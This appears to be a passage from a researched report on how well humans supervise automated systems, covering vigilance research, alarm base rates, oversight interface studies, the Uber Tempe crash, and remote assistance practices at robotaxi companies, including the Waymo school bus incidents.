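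People missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover while the watch continued, but those who took the break recovered fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports a decline of about 10% after thirty minutes and a slower one over the rest of the two hours, though Shalev calls the decline drastic. Later experiments confirmed this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, many times. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

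*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University in Canada, reproduces detection curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% of signals to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from about 70% to slightly above 50%. So a supervisor is still far from useless after an hour or two, contrary to Bainbridge's wording. But participants missed 15% to 30% of signals even when they were fresh, so a company would be wrong to assume that its supervisors catch nearly everything, even at the start of a shift.

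There is good laboratory evidence for breaks and rotation as a remedy. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, the Dalhousie review describes a 1958 experiment in which a thirty-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also helped.

It is less clear whether encouragement helps. Mackworth telephoned some participants after an hour to urge them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. According to the Dalhousie review, the improvement came from the interruption, and urging people to be attentive had no effect. Warning participants to expect more signals at a certain point also had no effect.

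Rotation conflicts with Bainbridge's point about handovers, though. If supervisors need fifteen minutes or more to get a feel for what a process is doing, a control room that swaps them every half hour will often have someone on watch who is alert but uninformed. Overlapping shifts would help but require more staff. Rotation does the least harm when the supervisor needs to know little about what happened earlier, as when checking whether a bus door is clear.

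### Why people miss rare failures

A person watching for a signal can miss it because they have become less able to tell signals from harmless events, or because they have become less willing to report one when unsure. Signal detection theory measures the ability as sensitivity (d′) and the caution as a criterion (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

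Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a supervisor starts the day by reporting 84% of real faults and 2.3% of harmless events. That gives d′ = 1 − (−2) = 3, and c = 0.5. An hour later the same supervisor reports 69% of faults and 0.6% of harmless events, so d′ = 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3 again, but c has risen to 1. The supervisor now misses 31% of faults, up from 16%, despite being just as able to tell faults from harmless events.

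Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes explains the vigilance decrement. Much of the evidence points to growing caution. According to the Dalhousie review, an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported the idea that people expect too many signals at first, then report signals less often as they learn how rare they are.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many apparent losses of sensitivity are an artefact. If people rarely raise false alarms, their false-alarm rate can't fall much further as they grow more cautious, so the caution shows up only as missed signals and looks like declining ability. Others have objected that this argument ignores a large part of the literature. A 2021 analysis by McCarley and Yamani found a loss of sensitivity, more caution and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all.

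What an employer should do depends on why a supervisor didn't step in. A supervisor whose mind wandered needs a break, while one who saw the fault but hesitated needs to be allowed to make mistakes and needs a pause button that does little damage when pressed in error.

Even when people are fresh, they miss a larger share of signals if the signals are rare. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. These rows made up 2% to 36% of the total, depending on the group. Groups that saw fewer of them detected a smaller share. In the cost example earlier in this report, one act in 200 was an error, a quarter of the lowest rate in the experiment.

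One answer is to plant test failures so that supervisors see failures more often. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups. Airport security software already does something similar. It inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that it was a test.

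Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer. Her objection is weaker if the supervisor learns right after each test that the failure was not real, which also provides the feedback that helped in the laboratory.

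Planted failures also let a company measure what share of errors its supervisors catch, which it can't learn from the ordinary log. But a precise measurement takes many tests. If a supervisor catches 40 of 50 planted failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. In the cost example, supervision stopped being cheaper when supervisors caught less than two thirds of errors, so 50 tests would barely be enough to tell whether it was cheaper. A high score on planted failures is also weak evidence that a supervisor will catch failures nobody thought to plant.

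### Relying on a system that usually works

Many supervisors have other work to do while they monitor a system. When the system usually works, they check it less and focus more on their other work. Psychologists call this automation complacency.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how such complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

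After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Participants who only had to monitor caught failures very efficiently with either routine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review of such studies, likewise concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

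The sessions lasted half an hour each, which is about when Mackworth's participants began to flag, so they don't show that a supervisor with no other duties will keep noticing failures. Taking away a supervisor's other tasks may reduce complacency, but it leaves the risk of the vigilance decrement over a long shift. And no one would want to vary a system's reliability just to keep its supervisor alert.

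How much of the job the system does also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, people and machines together did better on routine work, and people had a lighter workload. When the automation failed, however, people with more of it coped worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, and a system with a human on the loop always both chooses and acts.

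Jamieson and Skraaning object that these 18 experiments cannot support conclusions about complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex technological systems are fundamentally different, and that the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. This is a fair reason to distrust any precise forecast for a control room, but it is no reason to expect people supervising complex systems to do better than people did with simple ones.

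Some evidence supports giving the supervisor something active to do. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) compared full automation with partial automation, in which the computer located and identified a target but the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation. But a pilot who makes that decision is in the loop for it, so the experiment is better evidence for leaving some decisions to people than for any method of monitoring.

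Watching does not seem restful either. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between driving a car and supervising one that partly drives itself. Supervisors who look idle may therefore have no capacity for the extra tasks an employer gives them.

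### When the system calls the supervisor

If people watch badly, the system could watch instead and alert them when it needs help. Bainbridge thought this was unavoidable and wanted audible alarms. *Vigilance and Target Detection* supports using sound, since people on a long watch detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and do better still when they can both hear and see the same signal.

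Most alarms about rare events are false, even when the detector is good. Suppose a system carries out 1,000,000 acts, of which 0.1% are bad, and a detector flags 95% of the bad acts and 2% of the good ones.

- Of the 1,000 bad acts, it flags 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 good acts, it flags 19,980.
- The supervisor receives 20,930 alarms, and 950 ÷ 20,930 = 4.5% of them are real.

In general, if p is the share of bad acts, s the share of bad acts that the detector flags and f the share of good acts that it flags, then

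share of alarms that are real = p·s ÷ [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

Good acts outnumber bad ones so heavily that f matters far more than s. Raising s from 95% to 100% would add only 50 real alarms.

| Change from the starting figures | Total alarms | Share that are real | Bad acts with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,930 | 4.5% | 50 |
| Stricter setting: flags 80% of bad acts and 0.2% of good ones | 2,798 | 28.6% | 200 |
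| Better detector: flags 95% of bad acts and 0.1% of good ones | 1,949 | 48.7% | 50 |
| Worse system: 1% of acts are bad | 29,300 | 32.4% | 500 |

Only a better detector makes alarms more believable without letting more bad acts through. A stricter setting makes alarms more believable but lets four times as many bad acts through. The last row shows that alarms also become more believable when the system gets worse.

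At 30 seconds per alarm, the starting case would take 174 hours of work, eight of them spent on real problems. *Humans and Automation*, a review of how people use and neglect automation, identifies false alarms as a common reason for neglect and notes that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is.

Even so, the detector in the starting case helps the supervisor a great deal. One in 1,000 of all acts is bad, compared with one in 22 of the flagged acts, and people are more likely to notice a bad act when bad acts are more common. If the supervisor recognises 80% of the real alarms, the supervisor and detector together catch 760 of the 1,000 bad acts. No person could catch that many by looking through all million acts.

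A supervisor who relies on alarms has no reason to look at the 50 bad acts that trigger none, and those acts are unlikely to be a random sample. A detector that uses the same sensors or the same model as the system it checks will tend to miss what that system misses. If a bus leaves with a coat caught in its door because the camera software did not recognise the coat, an alarm that uses the same software will not sound, but a pressure sensor in the door might detect the coat. The 95% figure can also mislead, because engineers can measure it only on the kinds of failure they already know about.

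Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system itself isn't working. She suggested "alarms on alarms", but those could also fail without anyone noticing. Supervisors can partly address this by randomly checking acts that triggered no alarm, but if 50 of about 979,000 unflagged acts were bad, they would have to check about 20,000 on average to find one.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

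The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software labels her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and keeps changing the label |
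| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision, but holds back any response for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The supervisor takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, for more than four seconds the car had detected something ahead, but nothing triggered an alert to the operator.

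Uber added the one-second delay because the software often raised false alarms, and Uber did not want the car to brake hard each time. It relied on the supervisor to handle real emergencies during that second, but the car did not warn her until the second was over. She then had a fifth of a second to respond, while drivers in the takeover experiments needed an average of 2.72 seconds after an alert.

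The safety driver could still have seen Herzberg herself. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and attributed this to her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

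Uber had made such distraction more likely. In late 2017 it cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. It banned phone use and pointed a camera at the supervisor, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so the car had no independent backup when that software failed. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its staff and lack of measures against complacency.

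After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in the car and began to monitor supervisors' attention in real time. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. They charged the supervisor with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The Uber crash shows how the weaknesses in this arrangement can coincide. Uber's detector raised too many false alarms, so the company muted it and relied on a person, whom it left alone at night with a car that usually drove well. A single crash can't show how often supervisors look away or how many crashes they prevent.

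### What better displays can do

Recent experiments have tested ways to help supervisors by changing what they see and feel. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone. After about ten seconds, a sound announced a hazard and up to three other vehicles closed in. Participants either watched three large screens, wore a vest that vibrated on the side the danger came from, with the screens off, or used both. Each person completed 18 trials, three for each combination of display and vehicle.

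Participants rated their awareness of the situation higher with the vest. For the drone, the average score rose from 15.98 with screens alone to 21.52 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. Their workload did not differ significantly between the displays. Eighteen people are enough to detect a difference this large when everyone tries every display but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, too few to establish whether the vest helps more with drones than with cars.

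The experiment's design limits the conclusions more than the number of participants does. The scores record how aware participants felt, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. Participants with no picture at all felt better informed than those with one, which is a little worrying. The sound also told everybody when to pay attention, and the trials were short. The experiment suggests that vibration is a good way to direct someone who already knows there is a problem, but it did not test whether a vest helps anyone notice an unannounced failure hours into a shift.

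The strength of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is that it followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The tutors reviewed its conversations afterwards and commented on its mistakes, so they never had to react within seconds. They found the work repetitive, and one described it as "like a chore". They also could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

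In the ninth week the researchers added six features. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing odd cases. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, but the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. The study included eight people and only about three weeks of the new interface, which is enough to identify what makes such work dull and to suggest improvements. The researchers did not measure how many mistakes the tutors caught, so the study can't show that happier tutors catch more.

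Letting people choose what to review may affect how well they detect failures, as well as their morale. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark wrongly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. This is a sensible use of limited attention as long as the AI makes its mistakes where the supervisor expects them. But a filter that selects the most interesting cases could also cause supervisors to miss serious errors in dull ones.

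The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, which no display could fix. One tutor realised they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. The tutors asked for a common standard. Someone in charge of the course had to decide what counted as a failure, and until then nobody could say how many of the assistant's failures the tutors had missed.

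## How remotely supervised vehicles work

Companies that run driverless cars mostly rely on the car's software to detect problems and contact a person when it may not be able to handle a situation, rather than having staff constantly watch a screen. This spares staff much of the boredom that makes people miss rare signals, but they hear about a problem only if the software detects it.

Remote staff can monitor a vehicle, assist it or drive it. In remote monitoring, they follow its position, condition or camera images without giving it instructions. In remote assistance, they respond to requests from its software or suggest a path while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, they steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle themselves. People often call all three "teleoperation", which hides the difference between sending a car information about a closed lane and steering it into another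 one.

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an investigation by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and the other six companies also sent letters. Markey's office then compared the answers in its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

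### One request for help

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a construction site where the cones could mean that either of two lanes is closed. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the software prompts a remote assistant to identify the closed lane. The assistant sees live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The assistant might mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

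Motional's software sends a proposed answer along with its question. At a crowded pick-up point, for example, the car stops and sends a description of the situation and a plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. This probably saves time when the plan is good, but it risks approval fatigue.

Waymo's software keeps driving while it waits for a remote assistant's answer, and it may resolve the question without help. Waymo claims in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look at the scene and respond.

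Guiding a car along a path can take much longer. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, 36 people guided a car about 50 metres by clicking on photographs of the road. They took 77 seconds on average with a full display, and 65 seconds with one that showed less while the car was driving itself. Everyone used the full display first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Trained staff would presumably be faster.

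When the remote assistant answers, the software decides whether to use the answer. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and went ahead when the road was clear. This check should work well when the advice conflicts with something the sensors can detect. It is much weaker when the assistant supplies a fact the software could not establish itself, because the software has little to compare the answer with.

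If nobody answers, or the connection fails, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Interiano gives the example of an Aurora truck pulling safely off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a suitable place to pull over. If Motional's staff cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays in that condition and the company may send someone to it.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies a car as Level 4 if it can drive itself and handle its own failures within set conditions, and as Level 3 if it needs a person ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the classification should depend on what the car does while it waits for remote help. He considers it Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but says Level 3 is arguably the better label if it pauses in a live traffic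 lane where a human driver would not.

Smith was writing after a power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. His test is useful because bystanders can apply it by looking at whether the car is blocking the road, without knowing how confident the software is.

### What seven companies disclosed

Only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive cars remotely. The latency figures below are one-way, and Markey's staff obtained several of them in follow-up correspondence.

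| Company | Remote driving | Where staff work | Driving licence | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
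| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | US | Worst case 333 ms |

According to Tesla's letter, staff drive a car remotely only after every other intervention has failed. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and only if the software grants them access. They can also move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, or reboot its systems.

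Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can make it move off the roadway at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and no other company in the investigation uses staff abroad. Markey's office objects that people without a US driving licence have not shown that they know US road rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff on those rules, and that only US staff handle collisions and other emergencies. Markey's office also worries about foreign laws on data and security. The licensing problem is probably easier to fix, since Waymo could give its overseas staff an equivalent test.

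Working hours and breaks differ between companies more than the job seems to require. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Laboratory results on long periods of monitoring apply only loosely here because answering requests is less monotonous than watching for rare faults, but twelve hours is still a long time to keep making quick judgments about unfamiliar streets.

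All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. May Mobility argued that the figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead people. Waymo called them trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. This last point doesn't justify withholding the figures, because Waymo could publish both the number of requests and the number of answers that changed what a car did.

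Motional came closest to answering. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share was about 6%. This shows that the software got better at handling such obstacles relative to other tasks, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on how much human help its cars receive. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week. That is about 706,000 minutes of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per trip, even if the assistants never pause between requests. The fleet drove about ten miles per paid trip, so people could not have been steering the cars for more than a small part of that distance. But two minutes is enough to answer several questions, and a car may be unable to finish its trip without one of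 those answers.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to investigate these practices. He is also working on legislation.

### How far a car travels during the delay

Latency matters more at higher speeds. At 40 km/h a car covers 11.1 metres a second, so it travels 3.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph (about 16 km/h), it travels about 1.3 metres in the same time.

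| One-way latency | Distance at 40 km/h | Distance at 16 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.1 m | 0.4 m |
| 150 ms | 1.7 m | 0.7 m |
| 250 ms | 2.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 300 ms | 3.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 500 ms | 5.6 m | 2.2 m |

Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres between a child stepping into the road and the brakes receiving the command, even if the driver reacts instantly. The delay also makes steering harder, because the driver corrects the car's position from an old picture, so each correction arrives late and can overshoot.

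A remote assistant who tells the car which lane is closed does not have to keep up with it in real time, because the lane will still be closed half a second later and the onboard software will brake for a child without waiting for anyone. Advice becomes risky when it concerns something that can change quickly, such as the colour of a traffic light.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no research or federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance. It criticises Waymo because latency is two thirds higher from its overseas centres than from its US ones, a difference of 100 milliseconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.1 metres in that time, but 56 metres if an assistant takes five seconds to answer. When people only give advice, how quickly and correctly they judge the scene therefore matters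 far more than the extra latency. Waymo argues that network connections matter more than geography, since its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency.

Tesla's missing delay figure matters more than Waymo's extra tenth of a second, because Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely. The speed limit partly makes up for this. At 10 mph, even a half-second delay each way adds only about 4.5 metres to the distance the car needs to react. That is acceptable in an empty car park but not beside a crowded pavement.

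### When advice cannot move the car

If a company forbids remote driving, its staff may be unable to move a car when the software doesn't. After the mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo attempting a U-turn stopped sideways in the road and blocked an ambulance. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer scanned a code on the car with his phone to reach Waymo's staff. He could get in about 30 seconds later, and he took almost another minute to switch off the software and drive the car into a garage. The ambulance had found another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

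Tesla defends remote driving on the grounds that its staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or field worker. But remote drivers can also crash. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla sent NHTSA four more crash reports in July 2026 and classified one as a remote operator collision.

The crash happened in Houston in May. According to *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), a summary of the report by the Chinese financial site 金融界, a car needed help to leave a dead-end street and ended up on a grass slope. While trying to free it, the operator drove it into a tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. Tesla had disclosed two earlier crashes of this kind in May, when it released details of 17 others it had withheld. It had not answered Markey's question about crashes in which remote staff played a part.

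*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, reports that by late November NHTSA's crash data included five cases in which remote operators had intervened. These crashes happened despite the speed limit, although it probably made the one in Houston less severe. Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators drive, so the cases can't show whether their driving is safe.

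Chinese companies disclose even less. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, writes that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote operators who can drive the vehicles, but does not give speed limits or say how often they do so. Waymo's letter also contrasts its own practice with that of "other U.S. and Chinese companies". Some passengers still waited a long time when many Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan, even if staff could drive the cars remotely at the time.

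### Whether anyone is on the loop

When a Motional car stops and waits for a remote assistant to approve its plan, the assistant is in the loop for that one manoeuvre, in Baum and Laux's sense.

If a Waymo car sends a question to a remote assistant and then resolves it without help, it does not need the assistant. The assistant is not clearly on the loop either, because Waymo's assistants respond only when the software contacts them, and the software may reject their suggestions. They are better described as advisers than as supervisors.

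Nobody at Waymo supervises the driving live between requests. Waymo states in its letter that assistants are "not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles", and its *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers for the same reason. Tesla's remote staff have more power over a car, but they too can connect to one only when the software assigns them a request.

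Zoox's staff monitor the fleet, but the company says in its letter that they are not "in the loop" until a car contacts them. An employee who notices a car behaving oddly would be on the loop if they could stop it before it contacted them, but the letter does not mention such a power. Motional's staff can sometimes direct a car to stop, for example near an emergency scene, which is closer to live supervision.

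The people most clearly on the loop are those who can take a fleet off the road, restrict where it drives or change its software. They set limits in advance and review the driving afterwards, but they do not supervise it live. In most of these services, "human oversight" means that someone will respond if the car requests help and someone else may study the recording later, though a passenger might reasonably assume it means someone is watching the car.

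### The school bus in Austin

An incident involving a Waymo car in Austin shows how an assistant in the loop can make things worse. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

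The empty Waymo was approaching the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, several human drivers passed the bus. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

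The NTSB has not said whether the car would have stayed stopped without an answer. If so, the remote assistant was in the loop for the decision to go. Either way, the car had stopped correctly and moved off after the assistant told it something false. Waymo does not have a second person watching what a car does with an answer, so nobody was on the loop to catch the mistake. Even a second person would have had only seconds to act.

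Overseas staffing and latency are unlikely to explain the incident, though Markey's office treats it as evidence about both, asking whether the assistant had a US licence and whether the picture was out of date. The assistant was in Michigan, and a delay of 150 milliseconds hardly matters when a bus has its stop arms out the whole time. An assistant in the US with a good connection can still misjudge a picture.

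The wording of the question may have made this easier. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a "No" to either would have released the car. An assistant who could see the bus but not the lights might have given the same answer as one who saw no bus. A safer design would ask the two questions separately and offer "I can't tell" as an answer that keeps the car stopped.

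The incident also casts doubt on all seven companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software requested help with the bus because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had a weak basis for rejecting the reply. Waymo could require more evidence for an answer that lets a car go than for one that keeps it waiting, because waiting another minute behind a school bus does little harm, while driving on could kill a child who steps out in front of the car.

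The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its inquiry was still under way in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, wrote in his commentary *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

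The January incident was one of many. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because of a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses. It told NHTSA that it had finished updating them on 17 November. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after that update. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing.

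On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate. Waymo says that its cars now behave much better around school buses and that it has received no citations since March. The claim about citations is consistent with NHTSA's count if most of the later incidents happened during the winter.

The school district noticed many of these violations because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. According to Koopman, the district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. The district could see the pattern but had no power to halt the cars, and Waymo chose to keep them running while it worked on a fix. That choice was a failure to supervise the fleet as a whole, and no improvement to the remote assistant's screen would have corrected it.

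### What a car should do after a collision

An earlier crash showed that a fallback meant to be safe can cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the car over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

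Pulling out of traffic is usually the right way to reach a minimal risk condition. Here it was extremely dangerous, because someone was under the car and the software had not detected them. The maneuver took only seconds, so a remote assistant who first had to connect and understand the scene had almost no chance of stopping it.

One remedy is to require a person's approval before a car moves again after hitting somebody. The person would then be in the loop for a decision where waiting usually does little harm and a mistake can't be undone. A stopped car may block an ambulance, but on most streets the trade seems reasonable.

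Waymo told Markey that it has designed its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed the collision. Alerts reach its staff in about a tenth of a second, but checking under a car takes much longer. The cars could repeat Cruise's mistake unless the software can reliably detect when a person is trapped, and Waymo does not explain in its letter how it would do this.

A Waymo collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 had a better outcome. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl ran out between stopped cars near a school. The Waymo, which had been travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. It stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed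 the car to the side of the road.

No remote assistant could have prevented this collision, but a person was useful once the car had stopped. The car also stayed in its lane until somebody had seen the scene. Waiting in the same way would have protected the woman in San Francisco. It is unclear from the NTSB's preliminary account whether Waymo's software always behaves this way.

### Advice or hidden dependence

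The companies argue that control should stay inside the vehicle. A car that drives itself can brake for a cyclist when the network is down, and it can check remote advice against what its sensors detect at that moment. Aurora adds that because its trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, a hacker who broke into the assistance system could not drive one. Remote driving would let an operator rescue a stuck vehicle, but it would remove some of this protection.

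Miller argues that asking for help is a sign of good design. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers when they are unsure, and people don't conclude from this that they can't drive. Software that never asked for help would either stop whenever it encountered something unfamiliar or continue with unjustified confidence. He adds that no company can test every situation in advance, and that waiting for a car that needs no help would mean accepting deaths that automated driving could prevent.

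The crash figures also favour Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own comparison, over 127 million miles, found 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. These results suggest that remote assistance is less dangerous than its harshest critics claim.

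In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman accepts that Waymo's remote assistants do not steer. But he argues that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, because the car cannot drive correctly without that information. Waymo describes the assistant's answer as just one additional input. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal is also one of many inputs to a modern car's computer, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving.

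Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2, where a person must constantly supervise the driving, for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help. This goes too far, since the remote assistant does not watch the whole road and the software still avoids collisions. But his main point holds whatever the job is called, because in Austin the assistant's one-word answer determined whether a car passed a school bus.

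Critics also worry that the public can't tell how much the cars rely on people. Markey's office notes that many cars pull over when they lose their connection to remote staff, and takes this as a sign that they need the connection. That inference is only partly right, because a car may stop as a precaution when it could have driven on. Motional gives this explanation for its own cars. But when a company refuses to say how often its cars need an answer from remote staff, it is understandable that outsiders suspect they need one often.

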